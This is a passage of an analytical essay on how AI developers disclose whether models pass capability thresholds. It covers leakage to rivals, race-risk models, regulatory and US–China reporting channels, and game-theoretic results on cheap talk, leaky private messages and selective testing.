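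Proof that a capability is feasible can strongly affect a rival's decision to pursue it. Suppose a research programme costs $20 million and, if the capability is feasible, has a 50% chance of achieving it. Success is worth $100 million. A rival that puts feasibility at 20% expects a return of $10 million, which is less than the cost, so it stays out. Once another developer proves that the capability exists, the expected return rises to $50 million and the rival starts work. A rival that had put feasibility at 90% would have expected $45 million and started anyway, so the proof would have raised its confidence but not changed its decision.

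A hint about where to look saves time instead. If 16 approaches seem equally promising and only one works, a rival that tries them in turn will need 8.5 attempts on average. A remark that narrows the field to two reduces the average to 1.5. Bostrom makes a similar point about attackers, who face a vast search for the most effective means of doing harm. He warns that publicly focusing on one's own greatest weaknesses makes this search easier. Naming the domain of a threshold, such as cybersecurity, gives a small hint of this kind, while describing the tools and training that got the model over the threshold gives a much larger one.

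Bits still measure the leak in these examples, but the secret is the approach rather than the capability level. Narrowing 16 approaches to two leaks three bits. Anyone measuring a leak should therefore first list what the rival would most like to know. A bare threshold statement reveals almost nothing about method, but the supporting evidence may reveal a lot, and so may the model itself if rivals can use it.

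Withholding details can also reveal information. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A developer that publishes full results for most domains but only a "yes" for one shows its rivals which domain it thinks is sensitive.

### What o1 gave away

OpenAI's o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, is a natural test case. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and reported that the model's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with more time spent reasoning. It hid the raw reasoning from users. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed a similar model that November, and in January 2025 it released R1 with downloadable weights and a paper on its training.

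In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI kept most of the data secret but gave away the idea and showed that it worked. DeepSeek's paper credited the o1 models as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning, which is fair evidence that the announcement influenced the field.

But rivals already knew a lot. Researchers had been publishing since 2022 on how to make language models reason step by step. In July 2024, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. In February 2024, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Two months is very little time to build a competing model from nothing, so DeepSeek had probably begun related work before September. The announcement may have persuaded it to commit more people and computing power to an approach it already had.

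OpenAI also disclosed much more than a coarse signal would when it released o1. It published scores, described the general approach and let people use the model. Had it said only that an unreleased model had passed some threshold in mathematics, rivals would have learned that the level was reachable, but not that longer reasoning was the way to reach it. The o1 case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a capable rival can follow a partly explained success than of how much a bare "yes" would reveal.

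### When rivals learn how close they are

The methods above measure what the rival learns, which a sender will usually count as a loss. Whether the rival's learning makes the world more dangerous is a separate question, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x*, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

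*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is near zero, luck almost entirely determines the winner, and when it is very large, the state with the better performance is sure to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that affects both states equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and losing to a rival that succeeds 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between the two states.

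Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations in a race between two states. If capabilities are unknown, neither state knows even its own. If they are private, each state knows only its own, and weaker states take less care because they expect to be behind. If they are public, safety depends on the gap in capability between the states, because the leader can be careful and still win only if its rival is far behind. In a fully decisive race, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.45 means a 50% risk of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 means a 90% risk.

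Making capabilities public therefore reduces the risk when it reveals a wide gap and raises it when it reveals a narrow one. Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness (*m*). In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information is safer when *m* is above about 6, and public information is safer below that. Unknown capabilities are always at least as safe as private ones. Higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public.

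An abstract of an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a correction to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose 2016 model found public information more dangerous. Their model assumed that the best performer always wins, and the earlier version reports that their finding holds only when decisiveness is high.

### A threshold signal in the race

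A threshold signal falls between private and public information, so the risk might also fall somewhere in between. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to later research, but their model is simple enough to work through one case.

Suppose two states' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the race is fully decisive, and enmity is 1, meaning each state thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. With private information, each state chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger state wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67%. With public information, the winner's safety level equals the gap between the two states' capabilities, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is the same.

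Now suppose that both states must truthfully announce whether they have reached 0.4, and nothing else.

| Announcements | How often | Risk if private | Risk after announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Both "no" | 16% | 87% | 87% |
| One of each | 48% | 65% | 64% |
| All cases | 100% | 67% | 73% |

The coarse signal is worse here than either silence or full disclosure. Two states that both pass learn that their rival isn't weak, but not how far apart they are. If one state is at 0.95 and the other at 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.475 with private information and 0.5 when the exact figures are public. If both states only announce "yes", it chooses 0.275, because it has to allow for a rival just behind it.

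This is an extreme case with a single threshold, and the result may well be different when luck plays a larger part and full publicity is the safer option. But it shows that a coarse signal is not necessarily a safe compromise between disclosing nothing and disclosing everything. If two rivals are both likely to be just above a threshold, announcing that they have passed it mainly reveals to them that they are in a close race.

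When only one side announces, the effect depends on the rival's own capability. Before any announcement, a rival at 0.7 expects a gap of 0.29 between itself and the sender. After the sender announces "yes" at a threshold of 0.4, that rival expects a gap of 0.15, so it has more reason to rush. For a rival at 0.1, the expected gap widens from 0.41 to 0.60. The sender generally doesn't know which of these rivals it faces.

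A threshold announcement could also change how decisive the race is, though the model holds decisiveness fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists grew surer that a bomb would work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining time to a bomb quite accurately. Proof that an AI capability is feasible removes the same kind of doubt, so it may push rivals towards the conditions in which knowing each other's position is most dangerous.

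### How far to trust the race model

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States knew it was close behind and launched its own satellite four months later. States that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have mostly stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa hid its bomb programme and did not set off a race. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but did not show them. The United States built up its own force, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet figures might have prevented this build-up.

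The model's creators chose the cases, and there is only one for each prediction, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The missile case is also open to another reading. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and in the public version of the model that belief should have led the United States to give up. The case fits the model only if we classify the information as private, which is easier to do once we know how the case ended.

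One experiment gives some reason to doubt that laggards relax. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved them along faster, but it increased their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led participants to take risks. Those risks were private, whereas a disaster in the race model affects everyone, so the result doesn't directly contradict the model. Still, a sender who hopes that a "yes" will make weaker rivals give up should consider that it may lead them to take more risks instead.

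Revealing more than a capability level can even make a race safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the period of rapid takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This works only if what they publish lets the others catch up. A threshold statement would not have the same effect, because it reveals a lead without giving rivals the means to close it. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint has much less effect than a common rule.

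### Why a short lag doesn't prove a large leak

The time rivals take to catch up is at best a rough measure of leakage. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that models with downloadable weights trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The estimates differ partly because the two bodies counted different things as catching up, and both are a year old in a field that changes quickly.

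Even a precisely measured lag would not show how much a disclosure sped up a rival. Suppose a rival would have reached some capability in ten months without an announcement, and reaches it in eight because of one. The lag is eight months, but the announcement sped the rival up by only two. Another rival, already close, has a lag of three months and would have reached the capability just as soon without the announcement.

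Rivals catch up by buying similar chips, reading the same papers and hiring each other's staff. Some also train on a leading model's outputs, and some may steal. Bostrom suggests that leakage may also depend on the size of the lead, since it could be infeasible to keep more than about one generation of a weapon secret. In that case, a leader that speeds up will mostly speed up its rivals too, whatever it announces.

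The starting point of a lag is also uncertain. Epoch compares released models, but developers often have stronger ones in private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by modeling an AI race in which rivals observe internal capabilities only after a delay. If a developer finishes a model six months before release and a rival matches it three months after release, the rival was nine months behind. Announcing the model at completion would let the rival start responding six months earlier than a release would.

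Estimating the effect of an announcement would require knowing what the rival would have done without it. The closest substitute is to compare capabilities that developers announced early with similar ones they kept quiet about until release. Changes in a rival's behaviour soon after an announcement, such as a new team or a large shift of computing power, would be better evidence than the date it caught up.

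## Choosing who is told

A sender can also try to limit what a rival learns by telling fewer people. But keeping the statement private is harder than it sounds, and the choice of audience affects whether anyone believes it.

### Four audiences for one "yes"

Suppose the sender's system has passed the 0.4 mark and the sender wants to announce only that. If the sender tells the public, its rivals find out at the same time.

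If a developer tells a regulator in confidence whether its system passed a threshold, secrecy rules protect the notice better than the fact it reports. The regulator may share the notice with other agencies, or a court may order its release. The regulator may also act on it in ways that outsiders can see, such as ordering new safeguards. Suppose the regulator visibly responds to 80% of notices that a system passed and, for unrelated reasons, takes similar steps after 10% of notices that a system did not. A rival that was 60% sure the system had passed becomes 92% sure when it sees such a response, without seeing the notice.

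A rival government that receives the statement through a private channel has the information immediately, without any leak. It will probably tell its intelligence agencies, and perhaps its own developers. It can also publish the statement whenever that suits it, for instance to embarrass the sender in front of allies who never received one.

Each partner in a small group is another possible source of a leak. If each of nine partners has a 5% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. In November 2026, nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA's account includes no duty to share capability results, but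 such a group would be an obvious one to tell.

### How a second audience changes what the first believes

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender that knows which of two states is true and faces two audiences. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants its action to match the true state. The sender's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences.

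Suppose a developer knows whether its model has passed a threshold, and can speak to customers and to a regulator. The table shows how much the developer gains, in millions of dollars, when each audience believes "yes" rather than "no".

| Truth | Customers believe "yes" | Regulator believes "yes" | Both believe "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| Not passed | +3 | −4 | −1 |

Customers pay more for a model they think has passed, but a developer with a weaker model soon loses some of those customers. The regulator imposes the same costly duties either way.

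If the developer speaks only to customers, it gains by saying "yes" whether or not that is true, so customers ignore it. If it speaks only to the regulator, it gains by saying "no" either way, so the regulator ignores it too. When it speaks publicly to both, a developer whose model has passed gains $2 million by saying "yes", while one whose model hasn't would lose $1 million by saying so. Each developer therefore tells the truth, and customers and the regulator can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

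Mixed motives, which earlier made a developer's silence hard to interpret, here make its public claim believable. This works only if the duties cost between $3 million and $6 million. If they cost $2 million, a developer with a weaker model would also say "yes", and if they cost $7 million, no developer would. A regulator that lightens the duties to encourage openness could therefore make public claims uninformative.

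A second audience can also make an honest signal uninformative. Suppose the regulator is replaced by a security agency that protects models from theft. This protection is worth $4 million to a developer whose model has passed, but a developer with a weaker model would lose $2 million by accepting it, because the restrictions cost more than the protection is worth. Neither has a reason to lie to the agency in private, so the agency can believe them. If the answer is public, a false "yes" still costs the weaker developer $2 million with the agency but earns it $3 million from customers. Every developer then says "yes", and the agency learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

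If fooling customers were worth only $1 million, the weaker developer would lose by lying in public. The agency's presence would then keep it honest with customers, who would have no reason to believe it in private. If both audiences would believe a claim in private, they will also believe it in public, because the sender would lose by lying to either one.

The agency's trust in a private statement therefore depends on how likely the statement is to stay private. If a confidential "yes" reaches customers with probability *q*, a false one earns the weaker developer (3*q* − 2) million dollars on average. The developer loses money by lying if *q* is below two thirds, so in this example the agency can trust the statement even when a leak is fairly likely. If customers were more lucrative, the probability of a leak would have to be much lower.

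### When private messages reach other receivers

In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) study what happens when a sender tells several receivers different things and some of them share what they were told with each other. Their sender commits to its disclosure rule in advance, unlike the sender in the last example.

In the model, a product is either good or bad. Each receiver buys if it thinks the chance of a bad product is low enough, and the sender privately tells each one "yes" or "no". Some of these messages then reach other receivers, who update their beliefs before deciding whether to buy.

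Their main example has three buyers. The first will act on a "yes" even if the sender recommends bad products as often as good ones. The second will do so only if the sender recommends bad products at most half as often as good ones, and the third only if it does so at most a thousandth as often. If nothing leaks, the sender's best strategy is to recommend a good product to all three buyers. It should always recommend a bad one to the first buyer, but recommend it to the second only half the time and to the third only one time in a thousand.

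But if the third buyer reveals a "no", the other two know that the product is bad, since a good one would have gotten a "yes". The sender's average payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002.

To prevent this, the sender can make "no" less informative. When the product is good, it tosses a separate coin for each buyer to choose "yes" or "no". It also recommends bad products only a quarter as often as before. A single leaked "no" then no longer proves that the product is bad, and buyers who received a "yes" still buy. The sender's payoff from a bad product is about 0.22, much less than before but far more than 0.002.

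Haghtalab and colleagues extend this into a general guarantee. If each receiver sees at most *k* leaked messages, the sender can keep every "yes" persuasive and still earn at least 1/2^(*k*+1) of its best leak-free payoff, which is a quarter with one leak and a sixteenth with three. If each extra buyer is worth less to the sender than the last, the loss grows only in proportion to *k*. In some other cases, the number of leaks needed to erase the entire advantage of private messages grows only with the logarithm of the number of receivers.

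These guarantees cover the worst possible leaks. When leaks are random, the sender can do better by making its most dangerous message uninformative. In the example, it always tells the third buyer "no". It gives up a sale it would rarely have made on a bad product, and a leak from that buyer no longer matters. If a randomly chosen buyer broadcasts its message, the sender keeps about two thirds of the payoff it would get from bad products without leaks.

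The same problem can arise with pass marks. Suppose one state will concede if it expects a capability of at least 0.7, and another if it expects at least 0.6. In private, the sender can tell the first state whether its system reaches 0.4 and the second whether it reaches 0.2. The first then concedes 60% of the time and the second 80%. If the first state tells the second what it learned, the second will sometimes find out that the system lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and refuse. The second state then concedes only 60% of the time, so the sender does no better than with a single public pass mark at 0.4.

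A confidential notice is therefore safest when every recipient gets the same answer about the same threshold, because they then learn nothing new by comparing answers. A developer that must answer truthfully can't randomize its answers, but it can decide before testing not to brief a particular audience. If it waits for the result before deciding, its silence reveals something about that result. None of this protects the developer from a rival outside the group, who learns from a leaked "yes" even if the message no longer persuades its intended readers.

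### What developers must tell governments

Existing legal channels are mostly for reporting things other than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The EU's channel is the closest in form. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, or of knowing that it will. The law then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", though the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

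This is a threshold notice based on computing power, an input used as a proxy for capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed the threshold in 2023, so a new notice reveals little about how a model compares with today's best. The notice also isn't fully confidential, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that includes evaluation results.

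California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones, every three months by default. A summary could disclose that an unreleased model has passed a threshold, but the Act doesn't require developers to state whether one has.

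Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires an incident report merely because a model passes a capability threshold.

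### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea with Chinese officials that month, in a proposal that left out chip export controls. The two presidents met in Washington later the same week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The White House wording is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

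Neither the US nor the Chinese wording on AI includes capability levels. The White House also left "incident" undefined, although its earlier proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

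In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would then share methods without committing to share results. Still, a threshold notice would need some common method first, because a government learns little from a "yes" if it doesn't know what the test was.

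VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the channel was not yet working and officials relied mainly on direct contact. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be a good thing but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz. Bessent later told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The public therefore learned of a private agreement from one party's account and had no text to check it against.

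The case for the channel rests on the risk that an accident is mistaken for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. Earlier notice that such agents existed might make an accident more plausible, but it could also make an attack more plausible. A private "yes" sent for this purpose would also be weak evidence on its own, since each government may want the other to think it strong whether or not it is.

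Even governments that are willing to share information may have little to send. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin argue that developers in both countries do not yet supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord on superintelligence, which leading developers signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing security problems but not to telling regulators about them. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

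China's government has wide powers over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin write that several agencies share oversight and some lack technical skill. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models.

Lee and Hedlin's argument is strongest for incidents, where a government needs logs and technical detail to explain what happened. A threshold notice requires much less information, and developers sometimes declare such results publicly anyway. But a government that repeats a developer's public "yes" adds almost nothing to it. The government could add something by vouching for the result or by reporting on a model the public hasn't heard of, but both would require the access that Lee and Hedlin say is missing.

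They call for binding rules on testing in the United States, with auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or government agency. For China, they suggest building on a framework by the developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia that sorts models into three bands. Developers can release "green" models in full, but must stage or restrict access to "yellow" ones and hold back "red" ones pending review. A government could share a model's colour without revealing its test scores. But the colours are based on how safe a model is to release, so "red" would be only a rough guide to its capabilities.

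## Being believed without an outside checker

A pass mark at 0.4 persuades only a receiver that trusts the sender to apply it. If nothing binds the sender to its rule, it can offer only cheap talk, and what the receiver can believe depends on how far their interests differ. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two views that economists sometimes take, that such talk will lead to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible.

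### Why only bands are believable

Suppose an agency is deciding how much to spend on defences against a new AI system. It wants its spending, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the system's capability. The developer knows the capability, but wants spending to be 0.05 higher than the agency does because it sells some of the defences. This difference is the developer's bias, *b*. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between actual spending and the level it wants.

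If the agency took exact figures at face value, a developer with a system at 0.50 would report 0.55. The agency would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would then add 0.10, and the cycle would continue, so exact figures can't keep their meaning.

Rough figures can be believed without an outside checker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender in effect divides the scale into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in. Bands make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose naming the middle band leads to spending of 0.30 and naming the top band leads to 0.73. A developer whose true capability is 0.40, in the middle band, wants spending of 0.45. Naming the middle band gets it 0.15 too little and naming the top band gets it 0.28 too much, so it tells the truth.

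For this to work, a developer exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two bands that meet there. Otherwise developers just to one side of the boundary would name the wrong band. Take two neighbouring bands, one from *x* to *y* and one from *y* to *z*. When every capability is equally likely, the agency responds to each band by spending its midpoint. A developer at *y* wants *y* + *b*, and it is indifferent if this lies halfway between the two midpoints:

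*y* + *b* = ½ × [(*x* + *y*)/2 + (*y* + *z*)/2].

Rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*,

so each band must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, each band is 0.2 wider than the last. Three bands fit, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 and cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth doesn't fit, because even if the lowest band had no width at all, the other three would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than the whole scale. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, derives the general limit: *N* bands are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

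| Bias | Most bands possible | Cuts | Fall in the agency's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

These are the most bands the two sides can sustain, and they may settle on fewer. With a bias of 0.05, a single cut at 0.4 also works. So does complete silence, because a developer has no reason to say anything meaningful to an agency that ignores it. Jiang shows that, before the capability is known, both sides prefer more bands, so it is reasonable to expect them to use all three. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such bands exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

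The developer's own temptation to exaggerate leaves it worse off. If it could bind itself to publish exact figures, its average squared miss would be 0.0025, all from its bias. With three bands, the average squared miss is 0.018.

The widest band is at the end of the scale towards which the developer wants to exaggerate. A developer that wants its system to look strong can credibly distinguish a very weak system from a fairly weak one, but it has to put everything above 0.47 under one label. If it wants its system to look weaker than it is, perhaps to avoid safety duties, the order of the bands reverses and the cuts move to 0.53 and 0.87. Fine distinctions near the top of the scale are then believable, because the developer would prefer its system to be rated lower. OpenAI's two remaining levels, High and Critical, are both near the top, so without other evidence they are more informative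 if readers think OpenAI dislikes crossing them.

A bias of 0.25 is enough to make talk worthless, even though both sides still want spending to rise with capability. The state that wants a concession is worse off, because it would say "yes" whatever its system can do, so the receiver would ignore it.

The receiver often doesn't know the sender's motives. Jiang describes a 2003 model by Morgan and Stocken in which a stock analyst may or may not share the investors' interests. Investors can believe the analyst's bad news but must discount the good news, because a biased analyst would say the same thing. Similarly, customers who suspect a developer of hype can believe it when it says its model has not reached a threshold. A regulator that suspects the same developer of hiding dangerous capabilities should find it easier to believe a report that the model has reached the threshold.

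### Counting the answers instead of checking them

When talk alone fails, the sender needs a substitute for the power to bind itself. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, start from the fact that outsiders often can't see how a sender chooses its messages but can count them. For example, universities' grade distributions are public, so a university that promised a certain share of A's can't quietly give everyone an A, but it could still give the A's to the wrong students. Lin and Liu therefore call a disclosure rule credible if the sender can't gain by swapping messages between cases while keeping the frequency of each message the same.

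In Lin and Liu's first example, a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are good. The price is fixed, and a buyer will pay it if a car is at least as likely to be good as bad. Each sale is worth 2 to the dealer, an unsold good car is worth 1, and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. Her best rule, like the prosecutor's, is to pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, which earns her 120. But she could pass 60 bad cars and keep all the good ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes out of 100, and she would earn 150. Buyers can work this out, and Lin and Liu show that no credible rule sells any cars.

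A school with 100 students, 30 of them able, faces the same kind of employer and would choose the same rule. But placing an able student is worth 2 to the school and placing a weak one is worth 1. It earns 90 by following the rule and would earn only 60 by passing 60 weak students, so the employer can trust its grades. Unlike the dealer, who is less keen to sell a better car, the school is keener to place a better student. If the sender and the receiver both gain more from a deal when quality is higher, and the receiver only has to say yes or no, Lin and Liu prove that the sender loses nothing by being unable to commit. If the receiver has more than two possible responses, this shared preference for higher quality may not be enough.

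A sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the true state gains nothing by swapping messages, so every rule is credible. This covers the government that wants a concession whatever its system can do. Cheap talk doesn't help that government, but if the receiver could see that the government says "yes" 60% of the time, as its rule predicts, the pass mark at 0.4 would work as well as it does with full commitment.

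This honesty is fragile because the state is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a small advantage either way would decide which it does. If it wants to keep its strongest systems secret, it is in the dealer's position and will say "yes" about mediocre ones instead. If it expects to lose a concession won with a weak system once the other side sees that system at work, it is in the school's position and will say "yes" only about strong systems.

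Lin and Liu's most discouraging result concerns the market for lemons, where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In their version, prices adjust to what buyers believe, and every car is worth more to the buyers than to the dealer. If the dealer could commit, she would reveal each car's quality and sell them all. Suppose she can't, and cars labelled A sell for $10,000 while cars labelled B sell for $5,000. She sells an A car that is worth $9,000 to her and keeps a B car that is worth $6,000 to her. If she swaps the labels, she can sell the worse car for $10,000 and keep the better one. She is then $3,000 better off, and the number of A's and B's is unchanged.

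This temptation disappears only if a car's label doesn't affect whether it sells, which means the dealer sells every car worth less to her than a single cut-off and keeps the rest. Lin and Liu prove that she could then do at least as well by saying nothing. A developer that can either license a model or keep it for its own research is in a similar position if better models are worth more to it in-house, so a plausible ratio of "yes" to "no" shouldn't reassure its customers much.

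Lin and Liu's main model assumes an unlimited number of cases, and they show that a large finite number gives nearly the same results. But a leading AI developer may announce only a few threshold results a year, which may be too few for anyone to check its ratio. Suppose it promises to use the mark at 0.4 but says "yes" every time. An honest developer would say "yes" five times in a row about 8% of the time, so after five announcements an observer would have grounds for suspicion but no proof. Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. If the developer lowers its mark to 0.3, it will say "yes" 70% of the time instead of 60%. An observer who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation would need about 140 announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

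The developer could instead promise a fixed quota, such as three "yes" answers for every five systems. With so few systems, a "yes" only means that a system is among the developer's best three. Even with honest labels, the best three of five average 0.67, which is below the receiver's bar of 0.7, so the developer would have to cut the quota to two.

In practice the count is even less informative than these figures suggest. Each new model tends to be stronger than the last, so a rising share of "yes" answers may reflect progress or a falling standard. The observer also needs to know how many systems the developer tested, but unannounced models aren't counted. Frequencies are probably more useful to a body that receives results from many developers across many kinds of capability than to a reader following one company.

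### Tests nobody hears about

A developer that commits to one public test and reports the result faithfully can still run other tests in private and publish only the flattering results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that this freedom can hurt the developer by eliminating the benefit of committing to the first test.

Their leading example has a receiver with three responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose an agency gives a developer nothing if the chance that its system is good is below one third, a small contract from one third up to two thirds, and a large one above that. Suppose also that 20 of 100 systems are good. With full commitment, the best public test passes all 20 good systems and 40 of the 80 bad ones. A third of the systems that pass are good, so all 60 win the small contract, and developers earn an average of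 1.2 across all 100 systems.

Now suppose that half of the developers can secretly run one more test, which settles whether the system is good. Ten of the good systems then win the large contract. The developers of the other 50 systems that passed disclose nothing more, and only ten of those systems are good. The agency knows this, so it puts their chance of being good at 20% and gives them nothing. A developer that foresees this will choose a different public test, but it can't recover the whole loss. By a formula that Dai and colleagues derive for cases like this, its best average is 1.05. It would earn 0.6 by revealing everything, so secret testing removes a quarter of the gain from commitment. In extreme versions of the example, it removes nearly all of that gain.

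Two conditions together produce this loss. First, the receiver must be sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender could run. If the receiver knew that the limit was three, the sender could run three meaningless tests and publish all the results to prove it was hiding nothing. This works almost as well if the receiver is nearly certain of the limit. Second, the best public test must sometimes leave the receiver with a belief that the sender could improve by revealing more. The agency's belief of one third is an example, because a developer with a good system can reveal more and turn a small contract into a large one.

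The judge in the prosecutor example never holds such a belief, because she convicts everyone who is flagged and knows that everyone else is innocent. In this case, there is an equilibrium in which the prosecutor gets the full benefit of commitment, no matter how many secret tests the prosecutor could run.

The conclusion also depends on how receivers react to surprises. Arieli and Stewart (2025) find that the sender can always keep the benefit of commitment in at least one equilibrium. But their definition of equilibrium allows a receiver who did not expect conclusive proof to keep doubting it. Dai and colleagues rule this out, which seems more realistic when the proof is clear.

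AI developers almost certainly meet the first condition. They can repeat an evaluation with different prompts, better tools or more computing time, often for far less than a clinical trial costs, and outsiders don't know how often they do. Whether they meet the second depends on the audience. If the receiver is only deciding whether to make a single concession, the pass mark at 0.4 is safe, because a "yes" already secures that concession and no one could prove that a failing system is at 0.7.

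The mark at 0.4 can fail if the receiver also offers a second, larger concession for systems at 0.9 or more. Suppose every sender above 0.9 can run a second test and prove its exact capability. The remaining systems that pass the mark then average 0.65, and the receiver refuses them. Senders would have to raise the mark to 0.5 to win even the small concession for any of them. Customers and investors also respond more favorably the more capable a system is, so a developer that tells them only "yes" should expect them to ask why it didn't show more.

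Publishing a list of planned evaluations in advance would help only if outsiders believed the list was complete. Medicine has tried something similar. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due in 2018 and 2019. About 41% of them reported within the one-year limit. They also mention that the drug company Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Companies hide or delay results more often than they falsify them, and the penalties for falsification are usually harsher.

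### Making a false claim costly

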